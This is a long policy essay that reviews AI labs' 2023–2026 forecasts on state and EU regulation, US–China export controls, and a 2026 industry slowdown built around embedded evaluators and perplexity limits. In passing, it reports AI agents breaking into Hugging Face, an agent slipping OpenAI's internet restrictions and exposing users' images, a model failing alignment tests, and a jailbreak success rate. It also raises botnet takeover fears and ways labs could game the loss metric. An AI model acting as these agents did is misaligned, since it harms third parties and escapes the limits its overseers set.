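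### Did the laws only copy the labs?

With SB 53, California legislators mostly made existing practice compulsory. They wrote in the law that major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. The law mainly added reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for dishonesty. New York's final law was much the same. Both outcomes fit Holden Karnofsky's observation that policymakers find it easier to require what companies already do. But both legislatures had been willing to go further, and the governors brought the laws back to what labs were doing. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it concentrated on the largest models. SB 53 does too, so that objection doesn't fully explain why he accepted one bill and not the other.

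Illinois is a partial exception. When Pritzker signed the law, some labs already invited outsiders to review their safety work, but none had to hire an auditor every year and publish the report. The practice may still become common before the duty begins, since six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would appoint auditors or evaluators. The content of the audits still fits the pattern, because each company writes the framework that its auditor examines.

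The pattern is weakest in Europe. The code of practice asks developers of the most powerful models for a safety framework much like the ones they already had, which helps explain why most signed it. However, the Act also requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI had stopped describing its training data by the time it released GPT-4. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes companies publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators. A European regulator can act on that information by ordering a model off the market. No lab had voluntarily given an outsider that power, and Amodei was still asking the US government to adopt it in 2026.

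## Forecasts about China and export controls

California and the European Union can regulate any lab that does business there, but they have little power over a company that builds and sells its AI in China. American labs give this as their main reason for not slowing down, arguing that if they stopped, Chinese developers would carry on and an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has set out this forecast in the most detail, in a series of essays that began in 2024.

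### From a coalition to "simply keep going"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. Countries that joined would share the benefits. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually give up competing and accept the same bargain. The plan assumed that democracies would act together and that the United States would block chip sales its own companies wanted to make.

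Three months later a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released models that came close to the best American ones at a much lower apparent cost. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the low cost was not unusual. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability fell about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's model was also weaker than American models from a year earlier, a gap he estimated was equivalent to roughly a factor of two in training cost. Training it for one-eighth (4 × 2) of the cost of those American models would therefore have been on trend.

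In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, a world he called bipolar. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar for a time, with only the United States and its allies having such AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips out of China.

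OpenAI made a related case in its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, warning that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It used this warning to argue for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It said the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use whatever data they liked and American companies lacked that right. In October it told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added only 51. These submissions were advocacy, and their forecasts deserve some suspicion because they supported most of what OpenAI wanted.

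By January 2026 Amodei no longer seemed to expect China to accept a bargain. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". Given AI's value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." He saw some chance of cooperation against biological weapons, because dictatorships fear bioterrorism too. Otherwise he wanted to deny China chips for a few years, to give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

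The central forecast is about what would happen if the democracies stopped, and it hasn't been tested because they never did. But the argument also relies on claims about how close China is, what export controls can do and whether Beijing will negotiate, and there is evidence on all three.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Stanford University's AI Index used ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7% higher by February 2025, which suggests that China had almost caught up.

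The research group Epoch AI instead combined the results of many tests into one scale and counted the months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. In an analysis published in January 2026, this delay had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to fourteen. Amodei made a similar estimate in January 2025, when he thought DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older.

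The two results are compatible. Voters may not notice a difference in ability that matters on hard technical work, and that difference can grow even if the delay stays constant. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, seven months of efficiency gains amount to a factor of about 2.2. If progress sped up to sixteenfold a year, they would amount to a factor of about 5.

Both methods also cover only models that outsiders can use. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap is probably larger than the public one. Anthropic's November 2026 pause in general releases could make China appear to catch up even if Chinese labs made no unusual progress.

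In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at "at least several months", and late in the year the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Anthropic thought the United States might be able to gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls. It is too early to judge that forecast or Amodei's about 2026 and 2027, but so far neither of the two worlds he described has quite come about. Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones, as he wanted, yet their models have stayed fairly close.

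Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs smuggle chips, rent computing power in other countries and carry out distillation attacks, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. If that is right, it weakens the claim that China would simply keep going, because a lab that learns partly by copying would slow down if the models it copies stopped improving, although it wouldn't have to stop.

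### Export controls and chip sales

The US government has changed its mind about chips several times since it began restricting them.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China; Nvidia sold a modified chip, the H800, instead |
| October 2023 | Banned the H800, but not the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | Announced limits on chip exports to most countries, which the Trump administration dropped in May |
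| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, which halted sales |
| Summer 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Said it would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25% share |
| January 2026 | Set rules for reviewing H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Tightened its chip restrictions shortly before a summit with China |

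Anthropic lobbied hard against the sales. On 2 December 2025, its representative Chhabra told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. In January 2026, Amodei conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected even these "seemingly common-sense proposals".

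Amodei's 2024 plan had therefore failed at an early step, because the government that was supposed to lead the coalition had decided to sell chips. The coalition has also been slow to form. In June 2026 he was still proposing one whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries. A US-led group called Pax Silica has worked on securing the AI supply chain since December 2025, but its members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so it isn't a coalition of democracies.

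However, permission to sell led to few sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and in September 2026 the licensed chips were still not selling, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Amodei had written that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, but he didn't account for China rejecting some of them.

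China's own chip production has not made up for the export controls. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This supports Amodei's view that chips are China's main weakness. It also makes it harder to explain why Chinese models are only months behind American ones, unless efficiency, copying and smuggling matter more than he expected. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

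### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. After their meeting in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan notes that they signed nothing.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a more definite result. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The quoted passages don't define an incident or limit what either country may build. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence",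 while China calls it the AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less in writing. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen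 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

| Meeting in 2026 | What a government put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China: the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | |
| Washington, September | Both: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | |
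| Shenzhen, November | China: AI should stay under human control | Trump: some joint guardrails are needed. Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions |

The military understanding is broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached when they met in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the 2024 agreement is better documented, because the White House included it in its written account of the meeting.

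None of this refutes Amodei's statement in January that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, since nobody has persuaded China to stop or even slow down. His wider scepticism about international cooperation on AI holds up less well. He singled out biological weapons as the area where restraint was most likely, but within ten months the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks in general and to warn each other about incidents.

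The talks also fit poorly with Anthropic's claim that productive engagement is most likely when the United States has a large lead, since they began when the lead was a matter of months. Anthropic could fairly reply that talks which limit nothing aren't yet productive. By September, Amodei had given diplomacy a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan for slowing AI, "to the extent this is possible", with verification as the main difficulty.

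### Did predicting a race help to cause one?

Critics believe that American labs and officials helped create the race they describe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US export controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. On this view, the controls led China to build its own chip industry and distrust American proposals, and Americans then took China's reaction as proof that they had been right.

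In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and, in the same essay, asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, securing the largest possible lead before negotiating may make an agreement harder to reach. Salib would still use the threat of throttling China's AI industry to get a mutual deal.

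Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's forecasts in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic's paper then moved the date to 2028. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected such AI by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates. His stronger argument is that if AI spreads as slowly as some earlier technologies, a few months' lead in models will matter little, and the long-term downsides of export controls will matter more. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate despite having strong suppliers. Ding also doubts that a larger American lead would make AI safer, and thinks tighter chip controls will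 undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

One reader replied that Ding had barely considered the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. That objection has grown stronger since May. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But faster research doesn't guarantee faster adoption, and most of Ding's historical evidence is about adoption.

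China's own regulation is some evidence against the view that its government would never hold its companies back. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency only three months earlier. Chinese companies had to wait for approval before launching their chatbots widely, so Beijing was willing to slow commercial releases to keep control. However, the rules are largely about political content and social stability, and they exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they don't show that China would limit how capable its labs' models become.

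Chinese labs also have a weaker record on safety. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the government's test is good evidence that a Chinese lead would reduce safety.

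The timing of China's policies is the best evidence against the claim that American predictions produced the race. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Both came before Anthropic existed and years before the 2022 export controls, so the labs' warnings can't have created that ambition. They may well have made it more urgent and an agreement harder to reach, but nobody can observe how China would have behaved without them.

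Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen the American president refused global rules, while Xi appealed for cooperation. The labs' forecasts had treated China as the main obstacle to an international agreement, but in November 2026 the United States was openly an obstacle too. Xi gave up nothing by making his appeal, however, and may not stand by it if asked to accept inspections.

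## The 2026 agreement to slow down

American labs doubted one another as well as China. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, it warned that a developer that stopped would fall behind less careful ones. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, didn't believe such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. Seven months later, the heads of the leading American labs were publicly calling for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their own work, but by early December the labs had not agreed on a limit that would bind them all.

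### Why no lab wanted to go first

Lab leaders had wanted more time since at least January. At Davos that month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the statement's warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next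 day.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a prevailing belief that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind. How much a lab's forecasts about its rivals matter depends on whether this is really a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so its expectations about the rival don't affect its choice.

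But suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two labs and racing together is worth 2. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. A lab that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 4p + (1 − p) from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better when p is above one half. In this version both labs would prefer to slow down together, but they can keep racing simply because each doubts that the other will slow down. A government that could enforce a slowdown would help in either version, whereas a rival's public promise helps only in this one.

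The employees' statement suggests that many people inside the labs took the more hopeful view of their situation, but employees don't set company policy. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Sam Altman was more supportive. He said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and he wanted the government to hold both the tools for pacing and the power to decide when to use them (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)).

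In August, OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety without waiting for other labs (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and similar but less severe incidents had happened at other labs, including Anthropic. A few days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed the two labs' roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public. Anthropic had predicted that other developers would carry on if one paused, and it did so itself after OpenAI's pause.

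### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that labs had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though progress would "still seem fast". He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the one that would let others verify a slowdown.

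Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But he considered current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

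This is a good argument about alignment research, but it leaves out other uses for time. Legislatures are slow, as are laboratory trials like the one on biological weapons that Anthropic later supported, and both could have used the extra time. Amodei's objection is that a pause in 2023 would have been useless, whereas Anthropic's objection in February 2026 was that pausing alone would be self-defeating. Improvements in models have resolved the first objection but don't affect the second.

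His most urgent warning was about a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote on the same day that "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Hassabis also endorsed pacing that month. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, and quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's complaint that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.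 Neither point shows that the endorsements were insincere. The endorsers agreed on the aim of pacing development, but none of them named a limit, a date or a penalty.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly is legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. A company is free to slow down by itself, but if several do so at once, a court has to decide whether they agreed to it or made the same choice independently.

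Amodei wrote that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and that it would help if the government mediated. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for some weeks. They had therefore started before Amodei's essay appeared, and only weeks after Anthropic repeated in its July policy that the least careful developers would set the pace.

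On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, in an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating by asking for a waiver. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They want damages, an order stopping the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

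No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, which is the weak point of their case, because executives who say they share a goal haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. The labs' own record may help their defense, since a conspiracy is harder to prove the less they have coordinated in practice. But a signed limit on capabilities would give the plaintiffs the evidence of an agreement that their complaint lacks.

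In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell labs which conversations the government wouldn't challenge. Private plaintiffs like those in the *Buist* case could still sue, so guidance would protect labs less than the waiver Amodei wanted.

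David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged the labs to slow down without asking for rules. The challenge is partly fair, because no law prevents a lab from delaying its own model. But the labs' stated difficulty was that any lab that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. A voluntary slowdown by all of them would solve that problem, but the more explicitly they arranged it, the more they would expose themselves to lawsuits.

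### What the labs did on their own

Both OpenAI and Anthropic took up part of Sacks's challenge, although Anthropic kept asking for rules as well.

| When in 2026 | Lab | Step | Did it slow the lab down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some frontier training | Yes, for about two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes, for eleven days |
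| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | It delayed a release |
| October | Anthropic | Gave six METR staff access like an employee's | No, but it lets outsiders check |
| November | OpenAI | Agreed to have four outside organisations assess it from within | No, but it lets outsiders check |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model and paused general releases of new advanced models | Yes, by at least six weeks for pretraining |

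OpenAI's pauses followed failures that gave it reasons to stop regardless of what its competitors did. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in one incident before the September pause, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

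OpenAI nevertheless said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) also reports the company's complaint that it increasingly has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to the same standards. After several weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, OpenAI still didn't know how careful its rivals were.

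Anthropic's delay is a more interesting test, because the company says no incident prompted it. In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

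Anthropic's restraint went beyond the pause in general releases. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and a third thought an insider would expose the delay if it were a sham. All three could be right, because a company can delay sincerely and still give up less than it appears to.

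Embedded evaluators are supposed to settle questions like this. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. The evaluators' access can also fall short. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, the company did not let it assess how much computing power went into capabilities research and how much into safety, which anyone judging whether a lab is really slowing down needs to know.

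METR's main estimate was that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range from 30% faster to three times as fast. At double speed, a lab that stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. Anthropic could therefore delay a model and still make progress faster than it had a year earlier.

Google and SpaceXAI appear to have announced no comparable delay. Leaders of both companies endorsed pacing and signed the White House Accord, and Google DeepMind joined the talks with its rivals. The Accord calls for controls and auditors but doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

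The labs also kept releasing models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, weeks after shelving its predecessor, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These launches were consistent with Amodei's statement that pacing didn't mean halting progress. But Anthropic announced its pause in general releases only after its newest models were out, when a pause would set it back least.

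### Perplexity as a shared measure of pace

Labs that want to slow down together need to agree on what they are slowing. In 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capabilities but didn't say how to measure that growth. On the weekend of 21 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure it.

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is a measure of how badly it does:

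Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text that the model has not seen, and pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity, and a limit on one is a limit on the other.

Pachocki published these scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 in 2022, GPT-4 scored 0.91 in 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.76. An unreleased model had reached 0.73. If the scores use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

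*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.018 in six weeks, which would have taken nearly a year at the old rate. That supports Amodei's claim that six weeks is substantial, if Anthropic's models have been improving at a similar rate.

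Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects new and transformative capabilities between perplexities of 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would go from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

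A loss threshold resembles an if-then commitment, but it is an important improvement on Anthropic's capability thresholds, which depended on tests that couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Labs already calculate loss, so there should be less room to argue about whether a model has crossed the threshold. The drawback is that loss doesn't directly measure danger.

Loss also isn't yet comparable between labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word has a total loss of 1.5, a model that treats it as one token scores 1.5 per token, while an equally good model that splits it into two scores 0.75. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

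Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

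| Model | Pretraining loss | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart, so a limit could have missed most of the progress in between.

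Kaplan also objects that a lab could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think labs could game the measure. They suggest that a lab could build an extremely capable model that predicts ordinary text badly because it never uses the letter Z.

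A limit on pretraining alone might also push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to measure. Anthropic has struggled to apply its own threshold for automated research, and METR could estimate the speed-up only within a wide range. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though worse than other pacing proposals, and could work as one part of a larger scheme.

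Pachocki himself had warned about comparisons between labs and about progress outside pretraining, so he and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. The exchange was also a small act of cooperation, since OpenAI gave its competitors a clearer view of its progress and Anthropic did the same within two weeks.

### What Amodei now asks of Congress

By the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to impose the limits that the labs had not agreed on. He outlined a law that would require labs to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. He had asked senators in 2023 to make labs test their models, but he now also wanted the law to limit how fast labs could develop them.

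He also wanted the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These terms make the law stronger but probably harder to pass, because companies would get no relief from state rules in exchange.

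Amodei called his plan an early outline of possible legislation and didn't predict that Congress would agree to it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the midterm elections and that calls for restrictions were growing.

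In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a small version of the speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into making future models more capable. The company can do this alone because a two-week delay is tolerable. A much longer wait would require a law or cooperation from its rivals, so the trial is useful mainly if one or the other eventually follows.

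OpenAI may not want the same law as Amodei, who wants Congress to set the pace. In July Altman wanted the government to make decisions about pacing, but in their 30 November essay he and Greg Brockman called for a moving limit on how far AI can exceed human intelligence without mentioning a role for government, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI's latest plan relies on the industry. The labs haven't settled on the form of a limit either. Altman recently described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

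### How wrong were the pessimists?

The labs' leaders called for a joint slowdown within seven months of February, so any prediction made that month that they wouldn't was wrong. But Karnofsky's forecast was about what companies would do, so calling for a slowdown can't refute it.

The best counterexample is OpenAI's pause in August, which came after the company found that Astra might have Critical capabilities. Its safety framework called for a halt in that case, and the framework was probably part of the reason a leading company slowed down on its own. The pause was short and some of Astra's training continued, so Karnofsky could still say that it wasn't significant. Anthropic's six-week delay is longer, but the company's policy doesn't seem to have required it.

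Anthropic's claim that a company will lose its place at the frontier if it pauses also looks too strong for short pauses. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model but still released one of the strongest public models in November. Anthropic had something closer to a six-month pause in mind, and nobody has tested whether a lab could recover from one.

The pessimists have been right so far about joint limits. By early December the labs had no common limit on capabilities, no agreed way to measure one, and no protection from antitrust suits if they signed one. But they had been working on the problem for less than three months, since Amodei's essay, and the perplexity proposal was only two weeks old.

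The pessimists' main mistake was to concentrate on competition, which gives each lab a reason to continue, and pay less attention to the chance that a lab's own models would frighten it into slowing down. OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked another company, and Amodei cited the same attack as one of his two reasons for changing his mind. If the labs are slowing down because they fear their own models, they may speed up again once they believe they have fixed the problem. Anthropic's delay is due to last until at least January, and Amodei says the company will extend it if necessary.

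## The forecasts scored together

In 2023 the labs expected too much of governments, but in early 2026 one of Anthropic's policy designers probably expected too little of the company's rivals. Scoring the forecasts together makes it easier to tell a recurring error from an isolated one.

### Seventeen forecasts

The table covers what labs and their staff expected governments, competitors or the whole field to do. It omits requests, such as Altman's call for a licensing agency, and labs' predictions about their own conduct, such as OpenAI's prediction that it would publish less.

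It also omits ten conditional statements whose conditions never clearly occurred:

- OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival, and its 2025 clause about careless competitors
- Anthropic's escape clauses of 2023 and 2024, and the two duties to delay in its Appendix A
- Anthropic's warning that a lab pausing alone among careless rivals would lose its place at the frontier
- Amodei's claim that China would keep going if the democracies stopped
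- OpenAI's warning that SB 1047 would drive people out of California
- Altman's threat to leave the EU if OpenAI couldn't comply with its AI Act

| About | Source | What it expected | By when | Confidence as worded | Outcome by December 2026 | Did it happen? | When? | How strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Seven companies, July 2023 | Regulation would replace their commitments | No date | Implied by "until" | Some state and EU laws, no federal one | In part | No deadline | Weaker |
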